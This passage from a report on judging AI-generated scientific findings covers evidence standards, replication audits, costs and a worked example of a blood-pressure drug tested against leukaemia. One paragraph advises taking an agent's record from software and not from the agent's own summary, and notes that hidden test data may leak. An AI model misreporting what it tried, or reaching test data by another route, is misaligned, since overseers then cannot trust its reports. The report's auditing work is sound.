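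| Record of what the system tried | Number of ideas and how it ranked them | Every hypothesis and analysis | The same, plus failed repeats | Every cell and animal study | Full record attached to the claim |
| Plan fixed in advance | No | For any claim to have confirmed an effect | For the repeat in cells | For the main animal studies | For the main experiment |
| Controls | Planned | Solvent alone, and a drug known to work | The same* | The same, in animals* | Solvent alone, and a drug known to work |
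| Blinding | Planned | Say whether used* | Whoever counts the cells* | Whoever assesses the animals* | Say whether used |
| Sample size | Planned | Report and explain* | Enough to detect half the first effect | Enough to detect the smallest useful effect | Report and explain |
| Independent replication | No | No, if the paper says so | One, in cells | One in cells and one in animals | One |
| Second method | No | No, if the paper says so | Another measure of cell death | Another animal model | Another measure of the same effect |

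A finding needs the least evidence when it is used to choose an experiment, because the experiment will test it. The overseer mainly needs to know how many ideas it was chosen from, since the best of 10,000 weak ideas may be worse than the best of 100 good ones.

For publication, accurate wording matters more than whether the finding is likely to be true. A paper can report that a drug "reduced living cells by 40% in one experiment" even if the drug probably doesn't work, because other scientists can use that information. Negative results should meet the same standard and be as easy to publish. FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that NIH's director has proposed a journal for replications and null results, which would help overseers count failures as well as successes.

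The sample size for animal work allows for how much effects shrink. Errington and colleagues planned replications large enough to detect the published effects, and the animal experiments needed 25% more animals on average than the originals. But published effects are often too large, and detecting an effect half the size takes about four times as many animals or cultures. The leukaemia laboratory would therefore need about 31 cultures per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% drop in living cells.

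Overseers should take the record of what the agent tried from the software, as in Sargsyan's accounting system, and not from the agent's own summary. A computer has checked the mathematical proof behind that system, but its protection has a gap that matters for biology. Hiding a file of test data does not help if the data are public, because the model can get them another way. The safest test data are therefore measurements that nobody has made yet.

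A finding needs more evidence before it is fed to other AI systems than before it is published, because the next system may build on it before any sceptical reader sees it. If an AI system proposes 60 drugs because of one false claim, as in the earlier example, testing them all at $1,000 each would waste $60,000, whereas a $5,000 experiment could test the claim first. A shared database should also record each claim's current probability of being true and the conclusions that depend on it, so that a failed replication lowers confidence in all of them.

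### Should AI findings face a stricter standard than human ones?

The argument for treating AI and human findings equally is that the strength of evidence doesn't depend on who produced it. A result that three laboratories have repeated does not become weaker when readers learn that a language model proposed it. A stricter rule for AI would also give scientists a reason to hide their use of it, and overseers would then lose information they need to judge the finding.

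Holding AI findings to the same standard as human ones may still be too lenient, because that standard is often low. Of the 193 cancer experiments that Errington and colleagues hoped to repeat, 78 came with a statistical analysis. For 63 of those, the team could get neither the code nor any further details of the analysis. An AI system that logs its work can easily do better, so requiring a log is reasonable even if few scientists keep one.

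The first reason for a stricter standard is the volume of findings. Even if the share that are false stays the same, other laboratories can correct only so many. Djulbegovic and Hozo warn that accepting some false findings can lead scientists to accept others, until a whole field is full of them.

Shared errors make the worst case much worse. Suppose an overseer accepts 100 findings from one AI system, each with a 90% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, about ten findings will be false, and almost certainly no more than 20. If all 100 depend entirely on the same assumption, there is a 10% chance that all of them are false.

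Fa and Culjak would call an AI agent's claims hypotheses until an experiment has tested them. They think this rule matters more as agents improve, because better agents produce plausible analyses faster. They also cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's view that no single experiment, however significant, is enough to demonstrate a natural phenomenon.

These are good reasons to distrust untested claims, but they apply to people's claims too. A scientist who analyses one old dataset in fifty ways creates the same problem, and Fa and Culjak acknowledge that it existed long before AI agents. Their argument supports a stricter standard for claims that lack new experiments, whether a person or an AI makes them.

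The best policy is to require the same probability that a finding is true before acting on it, whoever produced it, but to start from how often each source's hypotheses are true. Suppose the threshold is 80%. If 10% of a scientist's hypotheses are true, a positive experiment and one successful replication raise the probability to 97%. If only 1% of an AI system's hypotheses are true, the same two results raise it to 72%, so the finding needs a third experiment. If the AI system's hypotheses were true more often than the scientist's, its findings would need fewer checks.

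Overseers should be cautious for now because the record is short. If they don't know whether the base rate is 1% or 10%, they should ask for the third experiment when a mistake would have serious consequences. They should relax that requirement if independent tests show that the system's findings replicate well.

### How to spend a limited replication budget

A replication budget is meant to measure how often an AI system's findings replicate and to check the claims that would do the most damage if false. One set of experiments can't easily do both, because claims chosen for their importance aren't a representative sample of the system's findings. The NIH centres, for example, would choose studies partly for their likely impact, so their results would help assess those studies but would not give a general replication rate.

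To measure the rate, an overseer should choose findings at random from everything the system has reported. The developer should hand over the full list before the draw, so nobody can remove weak findings or prepare the chosen ones more carefully.

The table shows how well an overseer can tell, from different numbers of audits, whether 25% or 50% of a system's findings replicate.

| Random audits | Pass the system if at least | Chance that a 25% system passes | Chance that a 50% system passes |
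|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 replicate | 8% | 62% |
| 26 | 11 replicate | 4% | 84% |
| 42 | 16 replicate | 4% | 96% |

Twenty-six audits are enough for the usual standard of a 5% false-positive rate and at least 80% power. The overseer can often stop sooner, because the result can't change after 11 successes or 16 failures. Distinguishing a system with a 40% success rate from one with a 50% rate would take about 150 audits, so small differences between systems are rarely worth measuring this way.

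If the replications have 80% power, a 25% replication rate implies that about 29% of the findings are true, and a 50% rate implies about 61%.

Running 26 audits would cost about $1.4 million at the cancer project's $53,000 per experiment, or $60,000 at the Brazilian project's rate of about $2,300 per valid replication. However, the Brazilian project's laboratories supplied their own staff and equipment. Ovenden's *What a 7-Year Replication Project Says About Your Lab* gives a slightly higher total for that project, $240,000, or about $2,700 per valid replication.

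If laboratories discarded the same share of replications as the Brazilian project did, an overseer would have to pay for about 41 to get 26 valid ones. Ovenden reports that the project's founder, Olavo Amaral, advises laboratories to agree beforehand on what counts as an independent sample and which parts of the protocol they may change, and to check the data during the experiment instead of at the end. This could reduce the number of discarded replications.

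Time is another constraint. The cancer project took nearly four years on average to replicate a paper, and by then a developer would probably have replaced the AI model. Quick cell experiments give a more current replication rate, but that rate may not apply to the model's claims about animals.

A funder with $2 million could pay for 37 experiments at the cancer project's price. If it used 26 for random audits, it would have 11 left for important claims, which it should use where the result could change a decision. Suppose a trial requires a finding to have at least an 80% probability of being true. A finding at 97% would still be at 87% after one failed replication, so testing it again would probably not stop the trial. A finding at 69% would rise to 97% if the replication succeeded or fall to about 32% if it failed, so testing it would be a much better use of the money.

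### The leukaemia drug, from proposal to trial

The table follows the blood-pressure drug through the whole process, assuming it passes every check. The probabilities rest on invented figures, but an overseer could replace them with better ones and use the same method.

| Evidence so far | Claim | Probability that it is true | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposal | The drug kills leukaemia cells | 10% | Twelve-culture experiment |
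| First positive result | The same | 24% | Re-run the analysis, then repeat with better controls |
| Positive repeat | The same | 83% | Second laboratory, using another method |
| Second laboratory agrees | The same | 95% | Compare the dose with levels in patients' blood |
| Patients can tolerate the dose | The drug works in mice | 28% | Randomised, blinded mouse study |
| Positive mouse study | The same | 69% | Second laboratory, using another mouse model |
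| Second mouse study agrees | The same | 97% | Safety review and trial design |
| Trial begins | The drug will become an approved treatment | 12% | The trial |

The proposal's 10% probability is above the 5% threshold for a small experiment. The positive result would raise that probability to 57% if the experiment were sound. But the untreated cultures received no alcohol, and nobody yet knows how many analyses the AI system tried. If such problems turn a fifth of would-be negative results positive, the result raises the probability to only 24%.

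The probability is still above the 20% threshold for running a better experiment. Before paying for it, the overseer should have someone re-run the analysis and read the log, which costs very little. The laboratory then fixes its analysis plan, gives alcohol to both groups, grows 31 cultures in each, and doesn't tell the person counting the cells which group each culture belongs to. A positive result would raise the probability to 83%, while a negative one would lower it to 6%, in which case the project should stop.

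The second laboratory uses its own cells, confirms that they are leukaemia cells, and counts the dead ones under a microscope instead of measuring the cells' energy supply. If it also gets a positive result, the formula gives 99%. The two laboratories could still share an unnoticed flaw, so 95% is more realistic.

Next, the overseer compares the concentration that killed the cells with the concentration in the blood of patients who take the drug for high blood pressure. This costs almost nothing, because the drug is already approved and the measurements exist. If the cells die only at fifty times the concentration in patients' blood, the project should probably end here.

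Suppose the normal dose is enough and 30% of drugs that get this far also work in mice. The probability is then 28%, just above the 25% threshold for a mouse study. A positive study would raise it to 86% if nothing biased the result. Even a modest bias, turning 10% of negative results positive, would reduce that to 69%, which is too low for a trial. Animal experiments often fail to replicate, which is a good reason to use the lower figure.

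A second mouse study would cost $50,000 and be worth roughly $600,000. Without it, the evidence does not justify a trial, so the project gains nothing. The study has a 57% chance of a positive result, after which the trial would be worth about $1.1 million on average.

If the second study is also positive, the preclinical finding has a 97% chance of being true, well above the trial's 80% threshold. The team still needs an ethics board's approval, informed consent from patients and a plan for side effects, since a drug that lowers blood pressure could be dangerous for someone weakened by leukaemia. According to the FDA's draft, using AI does not remove any of the ordinary legal requirements for trials.

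Because the drug is already on the market, a doctor could prescribe it for leukaemia without waiting for the trial. If the chance that it helps patients is about 12%, prescribing it would make sense only if the benefit of an effective drug were more than seven times the harm of a useless one. Djulbegovic and Hozo describe a case in which doctors acted too early. Tens of thousands of women with breast cancer received stem-cell transplants based on early trials, until randomised trials found that the transplants did more harm than ordinary chemotherapy and brought no extra benefit.
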